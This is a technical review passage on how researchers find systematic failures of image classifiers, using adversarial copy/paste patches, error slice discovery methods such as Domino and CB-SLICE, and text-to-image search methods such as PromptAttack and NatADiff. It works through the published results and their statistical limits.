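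1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993

At this rate, about 33 of the 5,000 pairs would have no successes. At 1.7% per insertion, the expected number of such pairs falls to one, which is the number the researchers found. The insertions are not independent, because almost any patch may change the label of a borderline photograph. The true average rate is therefore probably higher than 1.7%, but we can infer little from the claim about how much higher.

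Some of these successes may not be due to the patch. ResNet18 misclassifies roughly three in ten validation images, and the targets are the classes it confuses most with the source. In many pairs, it probably classified at least one of the 50 unpatched images as the target. The success rate subtracts such errors, but Casper and colleagues do not state whether they also excluded them when counting pairs with at least one success. The 963 pairs with a patch that worked on half of the images are much better evidence of real weaknesses.

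### From clothing to traffic

The third experiment used classes with little in common. Casper and colleagues wanted to study how a vehicle's vision system might fail to recognise a pedestrian, where an unusual combination of ordinary features could be dangerous. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so they used ten kinds of clothing as sources: academic gown, apron, bikini, cardigan, jean, jersey, maillot (a swimsuit), suit, sweatshirt and trench coat. Eight of the ten targets were vehicles, including sports cars, streetcars, tow trucks and fire engines, and the other two were traffic lights and street signs. Pairing every source with every target gave 100 pairs and 1,000 natural patches.

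| | Confused classes | Clothing → traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Class pairs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked on at least half of the images | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with at least one such patch | 963 (19.3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that fooled the network on at least one image | 4,999 (99.98%) | 87 (87%) |

The share of patches that worked on at least half of the images was about 70 times lower than for the confused classes. The exact ratio is uncertain because only one of the 1,000 patches succeeded. Even if the patches were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which is still less than a tenth of the rate for confused classes. The researchers knew of no class-universal copy/paste attack between unrelated classes before this one.

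The results look much better by the lower standard. Casper, Li and colleagues report that 54% of the patches fooled the network on at least one source image, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. ResNet18 presumably confuses cardigans with fire engines much less often than envelopes with cartons, so fewer of these cases are likely to be errors it would have made without the patch. But a few unusual photographs could account for many of the successes. If someone in a trench coat stands in front of a bus, a patch that covers the coat may be enough to change the label to "trolleybus".

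The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the clothing images. A patch of this size can therefore push the network from clothing to traffic, but the selected photographs could not do so reliably. Casper and colleagues leave open whether this is a limitation of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks in general. The comparison of embeddings may rank effective photographs in the pool too low, or natural pictures may be too weak to move the network between such different classes.

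The 2021 tests with pictures of the target class somewhat support the second explanation, since the target's score stayed close to zero. If a photograph of a fire engine does not make the network output "fire engine", a photograph of something else is unlikely to do so. However, those patches were smaller than SNAFUE's, and the researchers did not select the best ones. Repeating the test with the clothing images and SNAFUE's patch size would be a fairer comparison. Researchers could also try every picture in the pool for one or two pairs, which would show whether SNAFUE had missed any that work. This would take 13 million insertions per pair, which is too many for a broad search.

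## How are groups of errors found in images that already exist?

SNAFUE makes new pictures and tests whether the classifier gets them wrong, whereas error slice discovery starts with labelled images that the classifier has already misclassified and looks for a property they share. An error slice is a group of images that share a recognisable property and that the classifier misclassifies unusually often.

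### Comparing error rates

A shared property is interesting only if the classifier does better without it. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, therefore compare images of the same class with and without an attribute:

e(class y, with attribute) ≫ e(class y, without attribute)

Here e is the error rate, the share of images the classifier gets wrong. The formula does not set a minimum gap. Liu and colleagues required an accuracy gap of at least ten percentage points in their experiments, as did Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Domino*.

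Waterbirds, a common test dataset, gives a small example. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and placed them on backgrounds of land or water, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images are on water, so the background is a spurious feature, one that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report how accurately an ordinary ResNet18 classified the waterbirds in their validation set. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

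| Background | Waterbirds | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 44 | 11 | 25.0% |
| Water | 775 | 30 | 3.9% |
| Both | 819 | 41 | 5.0% |

The gap is 21 percentage points, so waterbirds on land form an error slice. The 25% estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 44 images, but the true rate is very probably between 15% and 39%, still far above 3.9%.

Of the 41 misclassified waterbirds, 30 are on water and 11 are on land, so most of the errors are outside the slice. The problem with land becomes visible only after counting the images that the classifier got right. Someone who looked only at the errors might conclude that water causes the trouble.

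One small table is enough to find this slice because the dataset records each image's background. When a dataset records such attributes, a program can try every combination of them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes two tools, SliceFinder and SliceLine, that do this to find the groups with the worst results. Most image collections have no record of the lighting, the background or the objects beside the subject. A program then has to form groups from the images themselves, and a person or a program has to name what the images in each group share.

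### Domino: clustering images together with errors

Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to group images that have similar content and on which the classifier makes the same kind of error.

To compare content, Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a duck lies close to the phrase "a photo of a duck". Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping clusters. It looks for the clusters that maximise:

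ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

For image i, zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ the true label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in cluster j. The next factor is high when zᵢ lies near the cluster's centre, and the last two are high when yᵢ and ŷᵢ, respectively, are common in the cluster. The program alternates between estimating which cluster each image belongs to and adjusting the clusters to fit those estimates.

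The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the content. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10, which gives the labels and predictions a lot of weight. Suppose 90% of the images in one cluster have a certain prediction and 50% of those in another do. Based on the prediction alone, an image with that prediction fits the first cluster 1.8 times as well as the second, and the exponent raises this ratio to 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The researchers advise users to lower γ if the groups look incoherent and to raise it if the classifier does well on them.

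Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the proportions of predicted labels differ most from those of the true labels. If 90% of a cluster are waterbirds but the classifier labels only 30% as waterbirds, the difference is 0.6 for each of the two classes, giving a score of 1.2. However, the score is 0 if the classifier mistakes equal numbers of waterbirds for landbirds and landbirds for waterbirds, because the predicted and true totals match. Domino makes clusters that mix these errors less likely by starting each cluster with images that share a true label and a prediction.

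The last step describes each group in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, since otherwise "bird" would describe every group of birds. It then returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For ImageNet, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, so a description could contain only one such word.

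To test Domino, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,235 settings, 984 with ordinary photographs and the rest with chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known slice on which a trained network did badly, for one of three reasons: the slice was rare in training, an irrelevant attribute was correlated with the label, or many of the slice's labels were wrong. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. In the photograph settings, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

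The 36% may understate performance, because a trained network can have other real weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't count. However, a much simpler method, which makes one group for each combination of true and predicted label, beat Domino's clustering on the correlated attributes in photographs. When a network relies heavily on one spurious feature, sorting its errors by type may be enough.

### Jain and colleagues: a line between right and wrong

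Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also use CLIP embeddings, but they replace the clusters with a single boundary per class. For the class "old" in a set of faces, for example, they take validation images of old people and train a second, very simple classifier to predict which ones the original network gets right. This second classifier is a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary. It finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise:

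½|w|² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))

The value cᵢ is 1 if the network classified image i correctly and −1 if it did not. The first term favours a wide margin between the two groups, and the sum penalises images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. C sets the balance between these terms. Errors are usually rare, so the researchers weight the two groups equally. Otherwise, a boundary that put every image in the correctly classified group could have a low penalty.

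The value h(z) = w · z + b then ranks images from hardest (most negative) to easiest. The direction w is meaningful only if the errors follow a pattern, so Jain and colleagues test the boundary on images it was not trained on. If it predicts errors on those images no better than chance, the class has no simple failure pattern of this kind.

To caption the direction, they start with a general phrase such as "a photo of a person", with embedding r, and a list of more specific phrases. For a specific phrase with embedding c, they compute the added meaning:

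d = (c − r) / |c − r|

The phrase with the most negative h(d) describes the hard images. The formula in the paper's appendix selects the phrase with the highest value, which would describe the easy images, but the main text and the examples use the lowest.

The researchers tested this on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. They selected training images so that old men and young women outnumbered old women and young men by four to one. The two rarer groups made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed most images of one subclass, such as beavers, from each of the 20 broader classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures. The top caption was the name of that subclass in 80% of cases. This was an easy test of captioning because the only candidates were the names of the five subclasses.

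They also found patterns that nobody had planted. On ImageNet, the network's accuracy on tench, a fish, varied with whether a person was holding the fish, and its accuracy on red wolves varied with coat colour. A hand around a fish is comparable to a cat beside an envelope, but this combination already existed in the photographs.

For chest X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), the method mostly flagged images taken from front to back, a view that hospitals can use when a patient is too ill to stand. This view made up 38% of the images, 55% of the errors and 60% of the flagged images. From these figures, the network's error rate was about 18% on this view and 9% on the others. The difference is real but falls just short of the ten points that Eyuboglu and colleagues require, and the view was only slightly more common among the flagged images than among the errors.

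On CelebA, Jain and colleagues' method picked out the rarer groups more reliably than Domino did, and its captions were more general. For one group of errors, it returned "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face", while Domino's phrases included the name of the actress Carole Lombard. The method's main disadvantage is that a single boundary can show only one failure pattern per class, whereas Domino can return several.

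### Do people see a pattern in the groups?

Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino partly because earlier methods often returned groups with no property a person could name. Domino reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) had to exclude Domino's nonsensical descriptions before computing failure rates. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that Domino missed most of the worst slices on three datasets and that some of its descriptions did not fit the images.

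In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured coherence by asking people. They trained a ResNet18 to detect objects in everyday photographs and produced 20 groups of errors with Domino, 20 with a similar method called PlaneSpot and 20 by drawing misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, with 20 images per group. For each group, they described where they thought the network did badly and marked the images that matched their description. The researchers then collected new images that matched the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the new images that matched it was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the whole class.

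| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| Correct descriptions | 73% | 49% | 35% |

Even with the two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, about a third of the images in a typical group did not fit the description a person gave it, and 30% of the descriptions fitted fewer than ten images. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. Domino still had a statistically significant advantage over random errors, while PlaneSpot's advantage was not significant.

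More surprisingly, descriptions of coherent groups were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods cause this by selecting errors. For example, the network misclassified 30 waterbirds on water, so a program could fill a group with 20 of them. Every image would fit the description "waterbird on water", yet the network classifies 96% of such images correctly. A description therefore needs testing on images that the program did not choose, including ones the classifier gets right.

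### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to make the groups more coherent. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) link each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's space and measure a group's coherence by the number of links inside it. Their program, MCSD, chooses a group of limited size that has both large errors and many internal links. On photographs from Domino's benchmark and similar data, they compared methods by Precision@10, the share of a discovered group's ten strongest members that belong to the known slice. MCSD scored 0.47 for correlated attributes (Domino scored 0.36), 0.61 for rare slices (Domino 0.53) and 0.61 for wrong labels (Domino 0.52).

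CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues published in May 2026, takes its descriptions from the classifier instead of from CLIP. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts properties such as "medium size" or "lake" and then computes the class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE works in three steps:

1. It changes each predicted concept in the misclassified images and measures how much the class scores move. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect.
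2. It clusters the misclassified images by these concepts, favouring groups that share both the true concepts and the predicted ones.
3. It describes each group by the concepts that, if changed, would most alter which group an image belongs to.

The researchers tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors (MetaShift), and pairs of handwritten digits that the network had to add (MNIST-Sum). Each dataset has two known slices. These are the Precision@10 scores for networks that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards:

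| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| k-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

GEORGE clusters the network's embeddings within each class, HiBug2 tries combinations of up to three concepts, and Spotlight searches for dense regions with large errors. The last row shows plain clustering, which ignores errors.

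Part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from clustering only misclassified images, which Konforti and colleagues give as a likely reason for its success. In Waterbirds, the two known slices make up 5% of the validation images but about 44% of this network's errors. Precision@10 also uses the best match among all the groups. Ten random groups of ten errors would therefore score about 0.4, while ten random groups of ten images from the whole validation set would score only about 0.1. CB-SLICE scored 0.78, well above both, but k-means on the errors alone would have been a fairer baseline.

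The descriptions are more specific than "wrong background". One group contained landbirds that the network misclassified as waterbirds after predicting "medium size". In this dataset, about 94% of medium-sized birds are waterbirds, and almost none of those in front of a lake are landbirds. The network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so water alone does not explain these errors.

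However, the explanation applies to the concept model, which can have different weaknesses from an ordinary classifier. The concept model in the table classified 48% of waterbirds on land correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary ResNet18. The concept model also needs concept labels, and it can't be used to identify a cause that is missing from its list of concepts.

In medicine, images often come with text that can help to describe errors. Liu and colleagues extended Domino in February 2026 to use radiologists' reports and technical records along with chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR-JPG collection. They trained ResNet18 classifiers with three deliberate defects. One learned to associate tubes and other devices with the absence of a collapsed lung, one saw very few side views of enlarged hearts, and one had 30% wrong labels among frontal images with a finding. They repeated each test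 100 times with 1,000 training and 300 test images, and obtained these average Precision@10 scores:

| Information used | Devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and records | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Records | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image, report and records | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| All errors, without grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

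More information did not always help. The technical records include the viewing angle, which explains the 0.91 for side views. With wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations beat the baseline in the last row, which is the share of all errors that have the relevant attribute. Even this comparison favours the grouping methods, because the researchers used their knowledge of the right answer to pick the best of up to five groups. In a single preliminary run with wrong labels, precision more than doubled for nearly every combination when they clustered only the misclassified images, as CB-SLICE does.

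Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset has the same name. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a perfect score of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 on an ordinary network. A likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues rebuilt the validation set to match the training data, which left only 44 waterbirds on land, whereas the official validation set has balanced backgrounds. The lower score is probably closer to what a user would get, since the images available for testing usually resemble the training data.

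### What existing images can and cannot reveal

The errors in a slice occurred on images that people collected and labeled. A pasted square can have visible edges, and *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* notes the risk that generated test images can differ from photographs in ways that affect the classifier. Existing photographs avoid both problems, but Waterbirds is an exception because its images contain cut-out birds. Domino also needs only the classifier's predictions, while SNAFUE needs access to its internal numbers.

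Existing images also show how often a weakness causes errors. If the ResNet18 did as well on land as on water, its accuracy on waterbirds would rise from 95.0% to 96.1%. SNAFUE's success rate gives no such estimate, because it does not measure how often cats lie beside envelopes. However, the estimate is reliable only if the collection resembles the images users take. If the collection contains few waterbirds on land but users photograph many, the weakness will lower accuracy on their photos by much more than one percentage point.

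Rare features are hard to study this way. If an attribute appears in 5% of a class, a researcher needs about 800 images of the class to get 40 with the attribute, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class. The training set has more images but is less useful, because a network usually classifies nearly all of them correctly.

Clustering cannot find errors caused by a feature or combination of features that is absent from the images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slice discovery depends on what the evaluation data cover. Like ImageNet-A, slice discovery cannot reveal an error on a cat beside an envelope until someone photographs, composites or generates an image of the two together.

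## How do image generators extend the search beyond existing images?

A text-to-image generator draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Someone testing a classifier on a cat beside an envelope can generate a thousand such pictures instead of searching for existing photographs. The prompt also provides the label, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. If the label is "envelope", any other answer from the classifier counts as an error. However, the error count is wrong whenever the generator draws something other than what the prompt describes.

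### From errors to captions

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built a search that needs no list of things to test. They combined two existing models, Imagen, which turns text into images, and Flamingo, which describes images in text. The search looks for a caption z that makes the classifier f err more often on class y than it usually does:

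P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)  (1)

A second version looks for errors towards one target class, t:

P(f(x) = t | z, y) > P(f(x) = t | y)  (2)

On the left is the error rate on images x that match the caption, and on the right is the rate on images of the class in general. The program estimates both rates by generating images and counting errors. The search has five steps:

1. Imagen draws many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The program classifies them and keeps the errors, whose share estimates the right-hand side.
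2. The program groups the errors by the wrong label and then by the similarity of their embeddings. This step is optional and reduces the number of captions to test.
3. Flamingo describes the images in short sentences, and the program combines the sentences that best fit each group. Every caption begins with the original prompt, so it always names the true class.
4. Imagen draws new images from the caption, and their error rate estimates the left-hand side.
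5. The program shortens the caption. It tests each sentence separately with the original prompt, keeps the most effective one and tries leaving out its adjectives.

The caption for the fly mentioned a blurred green background and a yellow flower, which the last step reduced to "it is on a flower". Because the fourth step uses new images, a caption that matched a few errors by chance is unlikely to pass it. SNAFUE, by contrast, had only 50 images per class and had to reuse them.

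### Flies on flowers

Wiles and colleagues picked three source classes at random, chose a target for each by hand and ran the search on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet:

| Source → target | Added to the prompt | Target rate before | Target rate after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat → snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 0.11% | 0.64% |
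| Fly → bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish → chainlink fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 0.93% | 6.31% |

The flower made the bee error about 500 times as common, and the net made the fence error about 3,700 times as common. The ratios are this large mainly because the errors almost never occurred with the plain prompt, where it took 1.4 million generated flies to find 20 that the network called bees. Even on a flower, the network called fewer than one fly in a hundred a bee, whereas SNAFUE's best patches changed the label of at least half the images. The fence error is also open to interpretation, because the crayfish picture does contain a mesh. Wiles and colleagues describe it as a failure to determine which object is the main subject.

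Generated images were much easier for the network than photographs. It misclassified 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in ImageNet's test images, but less than 1% of each in images generated from the plain prompts. The researchers suspect this is because Imagen draws typical examples. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing prompts but not for predicting how often the network fails on photographs.

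Typical images also limit what the search can find, because it only captions errors that the plain prompt produces. When the researchers wrote their own prompt for a Persian cat walking in snow, the network labeled 0.016% of the images "snow leopard", five times the rate for the green background that the search had found. The generator also has biases. About 9% of the crayfish it generated were blue, while only one in 10,000 real crayfish is blue by one estimate.

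### Were the flies really flies?

If Imagen sometimes draws a bee when the prompt asks for a fly on a flower, the classifier is right to answer "bee" for those images. Such errors in only 0.72% of the images would explain the whole result.

Wiles and colleagues took two precautions against Imagen drawing the wrong object. They counted an answer as an error only if the classifier's three highest-scoring classes included neither the true class nor a close relative of it in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. This removes cases in which Imagen drew the wrong kind of lizard, for example. They also checked 2,000 images, ten for each of 200 classes. The object did not belong to the requested class in 3.95% of the images, and did not even belong to the same WordNet family in 1.45%. Porcupines were the only class that Imagen consistently got wrong.

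The check does not settle the question, because 1.45% is twice the rate of the bee error. It also used plain prompts, and mentioning a flower in the prompt could make Imagen more likely to draw a bee.

A second classifier, ViT-B/8, which is more accurate on ImageNet, provides better evidence. With the same two prompts, its rate of "bee" answers rose from 0.0002% to 0.0027%. If 0.7% of the pictures had shown real bees, ViT-B/8 should have recognised most of them, but it answered "bee" about 270 times less often than the ResNet50 did. Nearly all of the ResNet50's "bees" were therefore probably flies. The flower still raised ViT-B/8's rate 13.5-fold, a much smaller effect than it had on the ResNet50.

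### Other generators and real photographs

A weakness could also depend on Imagen's style of drawing, so Wiles and colleagues repeated the tests with 30 images per prompt from two other generators. With DALL·E 2, adding the flower raised the number of flies classified as bees from zero to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish classified as fences from zero to four. With Stable Diffusion, the errors rose from one to two for flies and from four to 16 for crayfish.

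They also collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. The number misclassified as bees rose from zero to two in the flower group, and the number misclassified as fences rose from zero to four in the net group. These small numbers are weak evidence. If errors fell at random among the 60 photographs in each comparison, two errors would both land in the flower group about one time in four, and four errors would all land in the net group about one time in 18.

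A larger test covered 36 more class pairs, running five ResNet50s on the first 100 search results for each prompt. In six pairs, the target error rate rose on real photographs. The classifiers labeled flying robins as hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. They labeled lighthouses on a small island at the horizon as submarines 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for lighthouses in general.

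In the other 30 pairs, none of the photographs produced the target error with either prompt. Wiles and colleagues presume they had too few images, which is plausible for rare errors but not for common ones. On generated images, the network had classified 75% of white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls and 42% of white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs. At similar rates, 100 matching photographs would contain dozens of errors. Perhaps the search results did not match the captions, or the weakness was specific to the first ResNet50 or to images generated by Imagen. A high error rate on generated images therefore does not guarantee any errors on photographs.

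To test more classifiers, the researchers captioned the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A and used the captions to generate 12,332 images that a ResNet50 misclassified. A second ResNet50, trained in the same way from a different random start, misclassified 78% of them. Three stronger networks pretrained on a larger dataset misclassified between 39% and 53%. Some of these shared errors may come from images that Imagen generated incorrectly, since those count as errors for every classifier.

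### Choosing the dimensions in advance

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) wanted a search that reliably reaches unusual images. They first measured how much a plain prompt leaves out by generating 40,000 pictures of cars and using CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and body type. With the plain prompt, at least one combination made up fewer than one picture in 10,000. When the prompts named the combinations, each made up at least 0.5% of the pictures, where an equal share would be 1%.

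Their method, PromptAttack, therefore begins with a handwritten list of dimensions and the choices for each. For minivans, the five dimensions were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. A subgroup z combines one choice from each, such as a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest. The program inserts these choices into a fixed sentence and gives it to Stable Diffusion as a prompt.

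The risk of a subgroup is the classifier's average loss on it, minus the part that no classifier could avoid:

R(z) = E[L(f(x), y)] − R_B(z)

E is the average over all images in the subgroup and L is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse. R_B(z) is the loss that remains because some images are truly ambiguous. Metzen and colleagues chose classes and subgroups for which the right answer should never be in doubt, so they set R_B(z) to zero. They then estimated the risk from 16 generated images:

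R(z) ≈ median of 1 − f(y | xᵢ)

R(z, t) ≈ median of f(t | xᵢ)

Here f(y | xᵢ) is the classifier's score for the true class on image i, and the second formula measures errors towards a target class t.

Badly drawn images affect the median loss less than the mean. Suppose the loss is 0.05 on 11 pictures of minivans and 0.99 on 5 pictures in which Stable Diffusion drew something else. The mean is 0.34, which looks like a serious weakness, but the median is 0.05.

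But the median also hides real errors that affect fewer than half of the images. If a classifier is confidently right on nine of sixteen images and confidently wrong on the other seven, the median loss is close to zero. PromptAttack would have missed the flies on flowers for this reason. It is suited to subgroups in which the classifier fails on the typical image.

Taking the median does not help when Stable Diffusion draws the wrong object in most of the images. The researchers reduced this risk by giving the word "minivan" 1.5 times its normal weight in the prompt. They acknowledge that there is no reliable way to recognise the remaining cases without a person or some other source of correct labels.

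### Combinatorial testing

The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Six dimensions with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, or 250,000 images at 16 per combination. Combinatorial testing selects a much smaller set of combinations. Its pairwise version includes every pair of values from two different dimensions in at least one test.

In this example, 25 tests are enough. The values of each dimension are numbered from 0 to 4, and the first two dimensions have the values a and b. The other four have the values a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, each replaced by its remainder after division by 5. Each of the 25 choices of a and b produces one test, and every pair of values in any two dimensions occurs exactly once. For example, the third dimension has the value 4 and the sixth has the value 0 only when a = 2 and b = 2. Fewer than 25 tests would not be enough,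 because any two dimensions have 25 pairs of values and each test covers only one of them.

Three dimensions have 125 combinations of values, so 25 tests can cover at most 20% of them. If a classifier fails only when a minivan is small, orange and in snow, the pairwise set probably does not include that combination. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests.

For the minivans, Metzen and colleagues used five dimensions with 4, 4, 13, 6 and 15 values, giving 18,720 subgroups. Covering the triples from the three largest dimensions alone takes at least 1,170 subgroups, and the program covered every triple from all five dimensions with 1,230, or 6.6% of the total. The search can still miss an error that needs four or five conditions at once, and a high-risk subgroup that was tested may have an untested neighbour with an even higher risk.

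*TestifAI* (2026) describes a way to estimate a classifier's robustness to untested combinations of changes from tests of fewer changes at a time. It reports small errors for all three-way and four-way combinations on four vision tasks and one language task. Averages over simpler tests contain some information about triples. For example, if a classifier always fails on one triple and the third dimension has five equally common values, its accuracy on the corresponding pair falls by 20 percentage points. With 15 values, the fall is less than seven points, which is easier to overlook.

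### Minivans that look like snowplows

Before testing real classifiers, Metzen and colleagues checked PromptAttack on errors they had created themselves. They used CLIP to classify images as cars or trucks by comparing each image with a phrase for each class. They then added phrases for the features of one subgroup, such as a red car, a car in a forest and a van, which made CLIP more likely to label an image matching all of them "truck". They repeated this for 20 subgroups, one at a time, and recorded how high PromptAttack ranked the right one among 100. With at least 16 images per subgroup, the ranking was close to perfect. This was a favourable test because the errors followed exactly the dimensions PromptAttack searched.

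They then tested five ImageNet classifiers on minivans. Some of the strongest errors were:

| Classifier | Wrong class | Minivan described in the prompt | Median score of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Snowplow | Small, orange, from behind, snowy forest | 0.317 |
| ViT-L/32 | Pickup | From the front, "sunny people" | 0.328 |
| ResNet50 | Police van | Large, green, from the front, "lightning house" | 0.323 |

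VGG16 classified 25% of Stable Diffusion's images of orange minivans as snowplows. The more recent ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1% of the same images, so Stable Diffusion must rarely have drawn a snowplow instead of a minivan.

Changing only one dimension, such as the colour or the weather, did not mislead another network, ViT-B/16, but when the researchers changed them all, it classified 300 of 1,000 minivans as snowplows. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a view from behind hides the front, where a snowplow would have its plough.

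The researchers also searched the web automatically for photographs that matched the prompt, then selected 16 by hand. The networks classified between six and eight of these as snowplows. This supports the finding, although the researchers report no comparison with photographs of other minivans. ConvNeXt-B made the error on six of the 16 photographs but on only 1% of the generated images. As with the flies, generated images gave a poor estimate of how often the error happens on photographs.

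PromptAttack also found a harmful error in images of people. The researchers tested two networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet, comparing only the scores each gave to the classes "homo" and "ape". One network scored "ape" higher than "homo" for up to 25% of the images in some subgroups, such as old African men with long hair. The generated men looked much alike, so the error probably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes.

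### When the generator ignores the prompt

Mistakes by the generator can mislead the search in two ways. If the generator draws the wrong object, the search reports a weakness that does not exist. If it draws the right object but ignores part of the description, the classifier's error is real, but the prompt does not correctly describe what caused it. The second kind of mistake was common in the minivan experiment. Many images from the "people" prompt contained no people, "lightning" usually produced a brightly lit scene, and some "from behind" images showed the minivan from the side.

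Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FailureAtlas*, measured how often such mistakes occur by generating 25 images of each of 758 objects and having another model identify what each image showed. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version used in PromptAttack, drew fewer than 80% of the images correctly for 162 objects (21%). The later SDXL Turbo fell below 80% for 91 objects (12%).

Adding one attribute made the task much harder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored below 80% on 84% of about 135,000 object-attribute combinations. This 84% figure is probably too high, because the judging model agreed with people on only about 86% of attributes, compared with 96% of objects. Cars also seem to be easier than most objects. In Metzen and colleagues' test with 100 subgroups, CLIP assigned an average of 89% of the images to the subgroup named in the prompt.

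Newer generators still make such mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when the prompt asked for a pink one, and that Flux.1-dev rarely drew a square camera. A search that depends on five attributes at once should therefore check what the images actually show.

### Steering the generator towards errors

Both searches use the generator as it is and wait for errors to occur. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) instead push each image towards an error while Stable Diffusion 1.5 is drawing it. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of 200 steps. NatADiff changes the estimate of the noise to be removed:

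ε̂ = ε₀ + (1 − μ) · ω · v_true + μ · ρ · v_both − s · β · g

The term ε₀ is the estimate without a prompt. The term v_true is the change from naming the true class alone, and v_both is the change from naming the true and target classes together. The direction g raises the classifier's score for the target, and β is the amount of noise at that step. The strength of each influence is set by ω, ρ and s. The share μ was 0.2, so most of the prompt's influence still came from the true class.

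The program computes g from several transformed copies of the image so that g doesn't just add faint patterns. SNAFUE does much the same for its synthetic patches.

Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images in each experiment, at about 103 seconds per image. When they steered the generator with a ResNet50 and chose a target class similar to the true one, the ResNet50 misclassified 99.3% of the images. Eight other classifiers, not used to make the images, misclassified an average of 64%. Those eight misclassified an average of 39% of the images from an older method that uses only the classifier's direction and the true class, and about 6% of ordinary photographs.

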